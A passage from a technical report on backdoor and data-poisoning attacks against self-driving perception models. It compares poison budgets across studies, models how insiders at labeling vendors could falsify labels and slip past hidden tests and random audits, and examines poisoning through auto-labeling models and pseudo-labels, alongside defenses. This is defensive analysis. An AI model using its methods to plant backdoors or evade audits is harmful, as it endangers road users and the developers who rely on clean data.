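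$$M(i,j) = \sum_{k} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}} \right|$$

Here $x_{i,j,k}$ is the value of color channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The attacker places the trigger where $M$ is highest within the road, then falsifies the labels, for example by shifting every lane boundary 60 pixels sideways. The attack requires control of images and labels and knowledge of the victim's detector. Careful placement helped only moderately. Random placement lowered success by an average of 3.2 percentage points for the LaneATT detector and 6.1 for the RESA detector.

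On CULane, a public dataset of mostly urban roads, poisoning 1% of the images gave success rates of 64% for LaneATT and 68% for RESA. The rates rose to 72% and 75% at 3% poisoning and to 74% and 77% at 10%, then fell slightly at 15%. Liao and colleagues state that 1% was 177 images, which implies a training set of about 17,700. They give CULane's size as 88,000, so they probably used a subset.

For the sideways shift, the success rate is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the false position. Accuracy on clean images is the same share measured against the true position. For LaneATT, both figures were 74% at the 10% poison rate, so the poisoned detector followed the false lines about as accurately as it followed real ones. At the 1% poison rate, the success rate was already about 85% of clean accuracy for both detectors.

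The attack's success rate fell to 57% on photographs of real cones, taken by day and night on closed roads. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to not having retrained the model on images from those roads.

### Poison budgets in published driving attacks

Published attacks on driving tasks have used between 16 and about 10,000 poisoned examples. One of these attacks, from *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also uses mud as its trigger and shifts the lane boundaries. The counts in the table come from the papers where stated, and the rest are calculated from the poisoning rate and the dataset size.

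| Attack | Task and training data | Poison rate | Poison count | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, false labels | Lane detection, TuSimple, 3,626 images | 0.6% | 20 | 15.8 to 24.6 degrees off course |
| Same attack | Same | 2.8% | 100 | 20.8 to 25.4 degrees off course |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lane detection, TuSimple, 3,626 images | 1% | About 36 | 67% to 88% of lane points |
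| Same attack | Same | 10% | About 363 | 83% to 95% of lane points |
| Liao and colleagues | Lane detection, CULane, about 17,700 images | 1% | 177 | 64% to 68% of lane points |
| Same attack | Same | 10% | About 1,770 | 74% to 77% of lane points |
| Parsons and Li | Lidar detection, KITTI, 3,260 frames | 0.5% | 16 | 63% of pedestrians, 83% of cyclists |
| *CIS-BA* | Object detection, COCO, 118,287 everyday photographs | 1.5% | 1,779 | Over 95% of video frames on average |
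| *BadDet+*, with altered training code | Sign detection, Mapillary, about 2,500 images | 50% | At most about 1,250 | 92% to 98% of signs |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Trajectory prediction, Argoverse, about 206,000 sequences | 5% | About 10,300 | 91% of cases |

The measures in the last column are not comparable. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues had to adapt the usual success measure from classification because a predicted path has no class. When measured by the percentage of lane points, several of the failed attacks that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison scored about 53%, which suggests that a detector that ignores the trigger would too. The lowest result for Zhang and colleagues' own attack at 1% poison, 67%, therefore indicates a rather weak backdoor, while 88% indicates a strong one.

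The smallest counts come from the smallest datasets. Researchers often choose a conventional poisoning rate, such as 1% or 10%, so the count depends on the size of the dataset. An attack listed with 10,300 poisoned sequences may have needed far fewer. In the lane attacks, using five or ten times as much poisoned data brought limited gains, so most of the effect was already present at the lowest amount tested. Either a minimum number of poisoned examples or a minimum poisoning rate could explain this pattern.

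None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned frames fixed while changing the amount of clean driving data. Applying the results for captions and language models to driving is therefore an inference, and roads differ from those settings in ways that could raise the minimum number of poisoned frames. When Carlini and Terzis tested dataset size, they always put the patch in the same corner of the picture. When they instead put patches at random positions in 75 of the 3 million pictures, the model barely learned the backdoor. A sticker or cone on the road changes position, size, angle and lighting from frame to frame. Random placement worked better than the fixed corner once they poisoned more than about 300 pictures, so a varied trigger may just need more examples.

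Clean frames can also contain the trigger, or something like it. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in 129 images of their clean data. A dataset a thousand times larger might have 129,000 such images, and their correct labels would train the network to ignore cones. For a common trigger, the backdoor's success could therefore depend on the fraction of frames poisoned, even if the number is what matters for a rare trigger. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing an unusual object or arrangement, as Han and colleagues did with their two cones.

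A defender should assume that a few hundred varied frames could be enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger and false labels, however large the dataset is. The evidence from other fields suggests this, and the driving experiments don't contradict it.

### When the true object is still detected

A high attack success rate can overstate what a given number of poisoned frames achieves, because the usual measure counts an attack as successful even when the detector also outputs the object's true class. *BadDet+* adds a true detection rate, the share of triggered objects whose true class the detector still outputs.

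The paper applied both measures to BadDet, an earlier attack that adds a trigger to objects and changes their labels. On the COCO photographs, a detector called FCOS assigned the false class to 99.45% of triggered objects but still detected the true class for 75.94% of them. Two other detectors, Faster R-CNN and DINO, also had success rates above 99%, with true detection rates of 45% and 58%. On traffic signs with the trigger at random positions, Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 94% and a true detection rate of 98%. Whether a car would stop for such a sign depends on how its software resolves the two conflicting labels.

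Raising the poison rate didn't eliminate duplicate detections on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, even when the researchers poisoned every image they could. On DINO and another detector, YOLOv5, a higher rate did suppress the true class. *BadDet+* links the difference to training. FCOS and Faster R-CNN can match several predictions to one object, while DINO and YOLOv5 match each object to one prediction, so a false label affects that prediction more directly.

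The success of attacks that make objects disappear also depended heavily on the detector. Deleting the boxes of triggered objects in COCO caused DINO to miss 97% of such objects at test time, but FCOS missed only 35%. Any tester would notice the attack's effect on DINO's standard accuracy score on clean images, which fell from 50.4 to 38.0.

The paper's own attack solves the problem by changing the training loss:

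$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{det} + \lambda \sum -\log\left[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{det}$ is the ordinary detection loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum covers predicted boxes that overlap a triggered object. For each box, $z$ is the score for the object's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The extra term is large when the detector is confident in the true class, so training pushes that confidence down. On COCO, true detection rates fell to about 3% or less. But adding this term requires control of the training code, which a labeling vendor or the owner of a fleet car doesn't have.

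The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* reliably made people disappear just by deleting boxes, so *BadDet+* is too general in concluding that data poisoning alone is consistently unreliable for making objects disappear. The *CIS-BA* task was easier, though, because an umbrella is much larger than the small square in *BadDet+*, and the attack only had to hide people, while *BadDet+* tried to hide objects of any class.

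### What counts as one example

Suppose a car's camera records ten frames a second and the car takes four seconds to approach a stop sign with a sticker on it. The recording then has 40 nearly identical frames of the sign. A researcher counting poisoned examples could count them as 40 or as one.

Most experiments don't test whether consecutive frames from one drive work as well as frames from different clips. In the TuSimple dataset, each clip has 20 frames and annotators labeled only the last, so the 20 images that Han and colleagues poisoned came from 20 different clips. Twenty consecutive frames from one drive might be much less effective.

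Carlini and Terzis's results suggest why. In a separate experiment, they tried to make the model misclassify one particular picture by inserting copies of it with different false captions. Three copies among 3 million examples were enough in 40% of the models they trained. To make the model respond to a patch on any picture, they needed about a hundred times as many poisoned examples, each using a different picture.

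Forty poisoned frames of one intersection are probably more like one repeated picture than forty varied ones. The sticker appears in all of them, but so do the same house and tree, and the network can associate the false label with any of these. The backdoor might then work only at that intersection. Nobody has tested this with driving footage, but if it is right, a defender should count the separate places and drives in which a suspected trigger appears, as well as the frames.

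How the developer groups frames into training batches may matter too. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that the model has to be updated on poisoned examples a certain number of separate times. If that holds for driving models, poisoned frames from one clip would be more effective when shuffled into different batches than when fed to the network together.

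A single frame can also hold many objects, and papers define their poisoning rates differently. In *BadDet*, each poisoned image has exactly one poisoned object, and the rate is a share of images. Another attack that *BadDet+* tested counts the share of eligible objects, so one street scene with ten parked cars can contribute ten poisoned examples. In *CIS-BA*, the 1,779 poisoned images contained 3,645 pairs of a person and an umbrella. At that ratio, the paper's minimum of roughly 1,060 images corresponds to about 2,200 pairs.

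Trajectory prediction has the same ambiguity. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) gives the poison rate as a share of altered scenarios. Its dataset, nuScenes, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, each with several prediction tasks. Five percent of the scenes would be 50 recordings but more than 50 training examples.

Near-duplicate frames can also inflate a success rate. *CIS-BA* filmed nine videos with 17,100 frames. The three videos that varied the umbrella's position involved only two people and two umbrellas. A 95% success rate over thousands of such frames is less informative than the same rate over thousands of different pedestrians.

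### From inserted frames to surviving poison

All these counts refer to poisoned examples that the model actually trained on. An attacker outside the company has to insert more, because the company discards most footage and reviewers may correct some of the labels. The poisoned frames still present and effective after these steps are the surviving poison:

$$\text{surviving poison} = \text{frames inserted} \times \text{share selected for training} \times \text{share that pass review with their effect intact}$$

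The last factor covers more than human review. A frame can pass every check and still have no effect, for example if it relies on one image-shrinking function and the developer uses another. A frame also no longer counts if a reviewer corrects its label.

Published attacks give little information about how likely a reviewer is to notice poisoned frames. Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned images, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. But the test used the images without their lane labels. A reviewer who saw the false lane lines drawn over the road would be much more likely to notice that they were 60 pixels off.

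The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the formula works. We assume that an attack's success depends on the number of surviving frames, and that it needs 30, which is in the range of the smaller lane-detection experiments.

| Invented example | Small dataset | Very large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Frames recorded | 40,000 | 10 billion |
| Frames used for training | 20,000 | 50 million |
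| Share selected | 50% | 0.5% |
| Share that pass review with their effect intact | 60% | 60% |
| Frames to insert for 30 survivors | 100 | 10,000 |
| Poison rate after selection and review | 0.15% | 0.00006% |

The very large dataset requires a hundred times as many inserted frames, entirely because the company selects a smaller share of its recordings. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned frames rather than their number, the attacker would need 0.15% of 50 million frames, or 75,000, to survive selection. That would mean inserting 25 million frames, which few outsiders could do.

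Selection may also help the attacker. If an odd-looking trigger made a frame twenty times as likely to be chosen, the share selected would rise to 10%, and 500 inserted frames would be enough for the large dataset. But reviewers could also be more likely to notice the trigger, so a smaller share of the selected frames might get past them.

A labeling vendor receives frames that the company has already selected, so its share selected is 100%. Under the same assumptions, it would need to poison 50 frames in either dataset. The size of the dataset gives no protection against this attacker unless the backdoor's success depends on the percentage of frames poisoned.

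The formula gives an average, which can be misleading when frames come in clips. Suppose the attacker of the large dataset inserts the 10,000 frames as 100 clips of 100 frames, and the company selects or discards whole clips. Each clip has a 0.5% chance of being selected, so the probability that none is selected is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. If one is selected, about 60 of its frames survive review on average, twice the assumed minimum, but they all show the same stretch of road.

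Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train backdoored language models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, and the success rate fell from 74% to 64%. A carmaker that retrains its model on a changing selection of footage may therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it exists, as long as the poisoned frames don't stay in the dataset.

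## Outsourced annotation

The number of labels one dishonest person at an annotation firm could alter depends on how the firm divides the work and how much of it is checked.

### How a labeling job runs

A labeling job starts when an engineer wants a model to improve at something, such as reading temporary speed-limit signs. A Waymo job advertisement for a labeling policy specialist describes the next steps. The specialist turns the engineer's request into precise written instructions and labels a few dozen examples by hand. These form a "golden dataset", which sets the standard before the full job begins. The frames then go into a queue of similar tasks for workers at outside vendors to label. One specialist looks after about ten active queues, resolves difficult cases that the vendors pass up, and monitors quality. The ad is undated but cites more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving,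 so it probably dates from 2025 or later.

The chain can be longer at a traditional carmaker. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that a carmaker's requirements may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. An expert at an annotation supplier complained of guidelines 140 pages long. Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, and some said they could do better work if they did. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, 2025) describes how flaws in the requirements carry over into the labels and then into the model. Vague rules also help an attacker, who can pass off a false label as a misreading.

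Reviewers then check some of the labels, and a second person may correct the first annotator's work. One interviewee said that checking everything by hand is "not economically viable" with so much data. Another described annotation companies that aimed for 95% accuracy and relied entirely on manual review to reach it. After review, the vendor delivers the labels and the customer decides whether to accept them.

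### Who labels driving data

Self-driving car companies rarely say how much of their labeling they do themselves. The same is true of AI developers generally, according to SOMO, a Dutch research organization. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta would not disclose which annotation services they used. Job advertisements are therefore some of the best evidence available.

Tesla has a large in-house labeling operation. Fortune (2022) reported that staff in San Mateo, California, and Buffalo, New York, spent hours labeling street signs and lanes. For a hiring event in 2025, Tesla sought full-time, on-site labelers, with no experience required, to work with its own tools on data directly from its cars. It was still hiring for this work in April 2026, when it advertised a post in Buffalo (*Technical Project Manager, Data Labeling*, 2026). In another, undated ad, Tesla expects supervisors to divide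 staff between labeling and quality control and to reorder the queues every day. These sources don't rule out some outside help.

Waymo uses vendors for at least part of its labeling and writes the labeling instructions in-house. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, said in 2022 that more than 2,500 specialized annotators worked on its footage alongside automatic labeling, but it didn't say whether they were employees. Outsourcing firms such as TaskUs market annotation to developers of autonomous vehicles. In-house and outsourced annotation are both common, but these sources don't contain enough information to calculate the outsourced share for any company or for the industry.

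In-house labeling removes the vendor's computer systems as a target, but the carmaker can still hire a dishonest worker.

### How many labels one person can reach

The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* shows how much an attacker's position matters. It relabels people under umbrellas, who appear in 1,779 of 118,287 photographs, and becomes unreliable with fewer than about 1,060 altered images. Suppose, using invented staffing numbers, that a vendor divides those photographs evenly and at random among 200 workers, with one reviewer for every ten.

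| Position | Share of labels within reach | Umbrella images within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0.5% | About 9 |
| Ten colluding workers | 5% | About 89 |
| One reviewer who can edit ten workers' labels | 5% | About 89 |
| Administrator of the labeling tool | Up to 100% | Up to 1,779 |
| Intruder in the vendor's systems | Depends on the account, up to 100% | Up to 1,779 |

Only the administrator, or an intruder with similar access, could reach enough images, because about 120 of the 200 ordinary workers would have to collude to do the same. A small group would also be working against the other workers' correct labels on umbrella images, which train the network to keep detecting people under umbrellas.

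The administrator can also change labels after the last review. Only an edit log or a comparison with the reviewed version would reveal the change, and the interviewees complained about tools that lacked traceability.

Whoever writes the annotation instructions can influence the labels in a whole queue without editing any of them. For example, they could add a rule to ignore a certain kind of cyclist, although every annotator would see it. Similar errors can arise by accident, and a network could learn them just as it learns a backdoor. An expert at an annotation supplier told Saeeda and colleagues about systematic mislabeling of subsets such as red cars, and suggested that supervisors might have interpreted the task differently.

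### Leaked data and altered labels

The best-known security failures in annotation are leaks. MIT Technology Review traced private images on social media to gig workers in Venezuela who were labeling footage from test versions of a robot vacuum for Scale AI, a large annotation firm (*A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, 2022). In 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept confidential documents about clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. In-house teams have leaked footage too. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that colleagues had shared private recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, 2023).

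All three incidents were leaks, and none of the reports describes anyone altering labels. To alter labels, an attacker would need permission to change files as well as read them. A leak could still help an attacker prepare, since some attacks require a copy of the training images.

The lack of a known case of sabotage is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a deliberately false label looks like any other mistake. A leaked photograph is easier to detect, since people can recognize it if it turns up on Facebook.

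### Backdoors planted through labels alone

Workers usually can't edit the images, so their simplest trigger is something already in the footage. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that such triggers are easy to find in public image collections. The researchers looked for everyday objects that appear alongside others often enough to serve as triggers, and released a tool that automates the search. Models trained on relabeled images learned the backdoors. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also assumes the attacker can only falsify the labels of selected images, not add images or change the order of training.

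A natural trigger also appears in ordinary test images, so the backdoor can lower accuracy on them. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that in earlier attacks of this kind, higher poison rates tended to come with larger drops in clean accuracy. The paper's own attack trains an image generator to find a pattern that resembles natural variation but is easy for a network to distinguish. It worked with as few as 0.1% of the labels changed.

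FLIP, a label search by Jha and colleagues, doesn't need the trigger to be in the footage. They suggest that colluding crowd workers could carry it out. The workers would need the training images and considerable computing power, since each experiment used 50 backdoored models and 25 runs of the search. They would also need access to the right labels, because FLIP picks the most useful images from the entire dataset. A group that controlled a random 5% of the labels could make only about 5% of the changes it wanted.

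Those label changes are also concentrated in one class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines a FLIP attack on CIFAR-10 that makes a classifier label trucks as deer when the trigger is present. The attack changed only 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%), but 1,297 of those were on trucks, so about a quarter of the 5,000 truck images in the training set had a false label.

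The triggers are another obstacle to using FLIP against a car. Dey and Islam mainly used a faint wave pattern that changes 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels, which no sticker or roadside object could reproduce. When they tried a small patch in one corner instead, the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time. Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%, but with patches in all four corners.

### Repeated labeling and hidden tests

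In repeated labeling, several workers label the same image without seeing one another's answers, and the majority decides. If a fraction $q$ of the workers collude and three workers chosen at random label each image, the colluders have a majority with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

For ten colluders among 200 workers, $q$ is 0.05 and the result is about 0.7%, compared with the 5% of labels the ring controlled without repetition. In the umbrella example, the ring would control about a dozen of the 1,779 images instead of 89. A colluder who falsified images where the ring lacked a majority would keep losing votes and might attract attention, but members who told each other which images they had been assigned could falsify only those where they had a majority.

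This protection roughly triples the labeling cost, and Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees already described cost as a limit on review. Voting also does not stop an administrator from changing the labels afterward.

Hidden test tasks are cheaper. The company mixes images with known correct labels into a worker's queue and checks the answers. A golden dataset could supply such images, though it is unclear from the Waymo ad whether Waymo uses its own this way. Hidden tests work well against careless workers, who make mistakes on all kinds of images, but a worker planting a backdoor can label every image without the trigger correctly and so pass any test that doesn't include it.

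Such a worker fails a hidden test only if the image happens to contain the trigger. In the umbrella example, each worker labels about 590 photographs, so if 2% are hidden tests, each worker sees about 12. Umbrella pairs appear in 1.5% of images, so the chance that none of the tests contains one is $0.985^{12}$, or about 83%. More tests would help, especially if the company deliberately included unusual objects and scenes.

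### What a random audit misses

In acceptance sampling, the customer checks a random sample of the delivered labels and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many errors. Suppose a batch has 100,000 labels, an attacker has altered 300, and the customer checks 500. If the checkers recognize every false label they see, the chance that the sample contains none of the altered ones is

$$\frac{\binom{99{,}700}{500}}{\binom{100{,}000}{500}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{300}{100{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.22$$

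The audit therefore misses the attack completely 22% of the time. Checking about 1,000 labels would reduce that to 5%.

A larger dataset makes the audit much harder. If the same 300 altered labels were among 10 million, a sample of 500 would miss all of them 98.5% of the time, and the customer would have to check nearly 100,000 labels to reduce that chance to 5%. If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned frames rather than their share, as experiments in other fields suggest, the attacker would not need to alter more labels in the larger dataset.

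Even if the customer finds an altered label, it may still accept the batch. If it accepts 95% accuracy, a sample of 500 can contain 25 honest mistakes, and chance commonly moves that number up or down by about five. In the smaller batch, the attacker adds an average of 1.5 errors to the sample, which would hardly affect the decision.

Counting errors separately for each object class can reveal an attack that the overall error rate does not. A random sample of 500 labels from the truck attack would contain about 15 false ones, an error rate of 3%, which would pass a 95% accuracy standard. But about 13 of the 15 would be among the roughly 50 trucks in the sample, so a count by class would show a problem with the trucks. The same approach could expose a backdoor in driving data if the categories match the way the attacker chose frames. A count by object class might miss a trigger such as wet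 pavement.

### Checking every label by computer

Dey and Islam test whether software can find FLIP's false labels without a trusted set of correct ones. One of their checks finds the 20 images most similar to a given image and calculates the share that have a different label. If most of those 20 images are labeled "truck" and the image itself is labeled "deer", its label is suspicious.

The result depends heavily on how the software measures similarity. Many existing defenses use features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Such a model has learned to treat the mislabeled trucks as deer, so they no longer look out of place. Dey and Islam compared these features with those from DINOv2, a public image network trained without the dataset's labels. They scored the check by the probability that it ranks a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would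 score 0.5. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, the neighbor check scored 0.546 with the poisoned model's features and 0.967 with DINOv2's. Features from a model trained on correct labels scored 0.995, which confirms that the false labels had degraded the poisoned model's features.

Their most effective check against an unsuspecting attacker compares each image with the average of every class:

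$$\text{suspicion} = S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{given}}$$

Here $S_{\text{given}}$ is the similarity between the image's features and the average features of its labeled class, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is its similarity to the closest class average. A score of zero means the given label is the best match, and a high score means another class fits much better. Because false labels distort the averages, the software drops the 20% of images furthest from each average and then recomputes that average.

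Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the classifier. They compared the result with that of SPECTRE, a defense that Jha and colleagues had recommended for use against FLIP.

| Attack | Defense | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
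| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Part of the remaining 24.3% attack success rate for dogs is ordinary confusion, since a classifier trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. The rest arises because dogs and cats look alike, so the neighbor check can miss a dog labeled as a cat, though it would catch any truck in the dataset labeled as a deer. Attack success rates also stayed at about 24% for two other pairs of similar classes.

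A good detection score didn't guarantee a safe model. For the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors, scored 0.959, and the class averages scored 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class averages. The score covers the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked images are deleted.

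An attacker who knows about the audit can evade it by using only false labels that look plausible. When the attacker chose labels to evade the class-average check, that check found 1.4% of the false labels, while the cruder neighbor check found 58.5%. With 5% of the data deleted, these evasive attacks succeeded only 14% to 24% of the time. Deletion accounted for four or five percentage points of the reduction, and most of the rest came from the limits the attacker accepted to avoid detection.

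The audit adds only about 8% to the cost of one training run. But the study covers one dataset of tiny images, and DINOv2 already recognizes their subjects well. A driving company could try the method by cropping out each labeled object and checking its class. This might catch a stop sign labeled as a speed-limit sign, but it would miss a deleted pedestrian box, which leaves nothing to crop, and a moved lane line.

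## Automatic labeling and pseudo-labels

A labeling model may process every drive a fleet uploads, while an annotator can falsify only the labels in one queue. The model also tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same thing appears. How far an error spreads depends on where it enters and what the software does with the label afterward.

### How an offline model labels a drive

A car has a fraction of a second to detect what is around it. A labeling model works on a finished recording, so it can take longer and use frames from after the moment it is labeling. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, built at Waymo, that uses only lidar.

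A detector first combines each lidar scan with the four before it, proposes boxes on several rotated copies of the scene, and merges the results. A tracker then links each object's boxes across frames. For each object, the software cuts out the lidar points from every frame where it appears, and a simple classifier labels it as moving or stationary. If the object is a parked car, the software merges all its points, fits one box and copies that box into every frame. If it is moving, the software fits a separate box in each frame, using points and boxes from the frames before and after.

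Qi and colleagues compared their software with three experienced labelers, who redrew the vehicle boxes in five recordings. The average labeler scored 86.5 on a standard detection measure and the software 85.4. The researchers then trained the labeling system on 79 human-labeled recordings, had it label another 719, and trained a smaller real-time detector on all 798. This detector scored 70.0, compared with 71.2 when people had labeled everything and 64.3 when it had only the 79 recordings. Auto-labels are attractive because a company can replace about 90% of its human labels with little loss of accuracy.

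*DriveFoundry*, used in production at the carmaker Xiaomi, uses the labeling model's confidence, the difficulty of the scene and disagreement between models to decide which automatically labeled samples need human review. Inspectors also spot-check labels from each object category and type of scene.

### Vision-language models that draft labels

Lidar often reaches only part of a vehicle, so a box fitted to the lidar points can be too short. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) addresses this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The researchers, working at the self-driving truck company Aurora, give the model several camera images of a vehicle and ask for its make, model, generation and factory dimensions. The answer sets the size of a draft box, which a human labeler then adjusts.

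Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It identified the make, model and generation correctly 98.1% of the time, and its length estimates were off by 26 centimeters on average, compared with 30 for a baseline that was given the type of vehicle. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels, such as a box that was 62 centimeters too short for a half-hidden Volvo SUV.

Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters from the chipmaker NVIDIA, automatically generates labels that explain driving decisions. Each label names what made the car slow down or turn and marks the relevant objects in the camera images. By default, the model receives the path the car went on to take. If a recording lacks that path, the developer can have the model predict one and treat it as the path the car took. The label then explains the model's own plan, so a bad plan could come with an explanation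 that agrees with it.

Another model judged how similar these labels were to experts' labels on 8,000 clips. Alpamayo scored 0.652 and Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.450. NVIDIA reports the same two numbers for a separate question-answering test, so one pair may be a copying error. Even if both pairs are right, a developer can't work out from an average similarity score how often the cause given in a label is wrong.

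### Where a false label can enter

| Entry point | What a single error affects | What spreads it further |
|---|---|---|
| Seed labels, the human labels that train the labeling model | Usually one object in one recording | Enough consistent errors to teach the labeling model a false rule |
| The labeling model | Every recording that sets off the error | Using the same model to check labels or train other models |
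| Footage that the labeling model misreads | One object, for as long as it is in view | Retraining the labeling model on its own output |

A single false seed label has little effect if many correct ones contradict it. But enough false labels could give the labeling model a backdoor, as they did to the image classifiers that Jha and colleagues attacked, and the model would then mislabel new footage. Each false label has more effect in a very small seed set. Some experiments use only 40 labeled images for ten classes, so one false label is a quarter of the labels for a class. However, seed labels are also the easiest ones for a company to check carefully.

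A backdoored labeling model makes the planned mistake only when the trigger is in the footage. If the trigger never appears, the auto-labels are as good as a clean model's and the driving model has no false examples to learn from. The attacker must therefore choose a trigger that occurs naturally or place one where fleet cars will record it. In a hypothetical example, if a company labels a million clips and the trigger appears in one of every 10,000, the labeling model would mislabel 100 clips from different places.

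Someone who can alter the labeling model's weights gets the same effect without falsifying any labels. Alpamayo's license allows anyone to redistribute modified versions, so a developer needs to know where its copy came from. Chen and colleagues ran their models through outside cloud services, where the customer has no control over the weights. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo as a labeler, a critic that evaluates driving, and a teacher for the smaller models that run in cars. Using one model for all three saves work, but a critic with the same weights as the labeler is likely to miss the labeler's mistakes.

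An attacker at the roadside can use the third route. Using an object to make a trained model misread a scene is ordinarily an evasion attack. But if the model is a labeler, the software saves the mistake as a label, which becomes dirty-label poison for the driving model even though the attacker never had access to the labels. The reflective ball that Parsons and Li designed to resemble a car might work this way if somebody built it. Some misreadings happen without an attacker. Qi and colleagues' system missed seated people and mistook some car-shaped objects for cars.

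The Waymo recordings last about 20 seconds at ten frames a second, so one wrong box on a stationary object could appear in up to 200 frames. These frames all show the same place, so they probably affect training far less than errors in 200 separate scenes would. The error doesn't spread to other recordings unless the object appears there too or the labeling model later trains on the wrong label.

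Data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples, can also multiply poison. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano, 2026) describes using a generative network to enlarge poisoned lidar datasets. The poison carried over into the new examples and affected classifiers' decisions.

### A chain of unlabeled images

In the Waymo experiment, the labeling model finished training before the smaller detector started. Semi-supervised learning combines the two steps. The model learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, using its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as training labels for the unlabeled examples.

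FixMatch, a method that several of the attack papers use, makes two altered copies of each unlabeled image $u_i$. The model $f$ predicts a class for the lightly altered copy. If its confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the predicted class becomes the pseudo-label $y_i^*$, and training pushes the model to give the same answer for the heavily altered copy $T_s(u_i)$. The loss is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_i m_i \, H\big(y_i^*, f(T_s(u_i))\big)$$

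where $m_i$ is 1 if the confidence exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is large when the model's answer disagrees with the pseudo-label.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found a way to make this process produce a false label. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a truck, $x^*$, as a bird. The attacker takes a picture of a bird from the labeled set, $x'$, and adds a series of blends to the unlabeled data:

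$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the image is the bird, and the model soon labels it correctly. The next blend looks almost the same, so the model gives it the same label. Once the model is confident about that blend, it trains on it, which makes it more likely to label the following one "bird" too. Eventually the model also labels the truck, at $\alpha = 1$, "bird". In one training run, the model classified the first image correctly after about ten passes through the data and began labeling the truck "bird" at around the eightieth.

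The attack worked against FixMatch in seven of eight attempts with 0.1% of the unlabeled data poisoned, or about 50 images in CIFAR-10. Across three training methods and three datasets, it succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Because blended photographs look odd, Carlini also generated more natural intermediate images. This version worked in nine of ten attempts with 1% poisoned. An attacker who didn't know any of the labeled examples got the desired label only about half the time with 1% poisoned.

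Better training methods were easier to attack. Carlini suggests that they learn more from the unlabeled data, including the poison. When he deliberately made the newer methods less accurate, the attack succeeded less often. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced successful attacks on MixMatch from five of eight to one of eight, but attacks on FixMatch succeeded seven times out of eight with either number of labels. With so few attempts, small differences could be chance.

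This attack changes the model's prediction for one specific picture, which the attacker must place in the training data, and does not create a backdoor. A car on the road will never record exactly that picture. The way a label spreads between similar images may still carry over to driving, since consecutive video frames already form a chain of small changes, but Carlini did not test video.

Video could also complicate Carlini's best defense, which records how the model's prediction for each unlabeled image changes after every training pass. Poisoned images stand out because their predictions follow one another along the chain. When the attack had worked, the defense separated them perfectly from the clean images. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which are common in driving footage, so a company would probably have to thin out its frames first or accept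 many false alarms.

### Backdoors planted through unlabeled images

Later work used this weakness to plant backdoors. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) first tested existing attacks. Dirty-label attacks failed because the attacker no longer chooses the label. If an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and ships, hoping the model will label them as birds, the model still labels them as trucks and ships and doesn't learn to associate the trigger with any one class.

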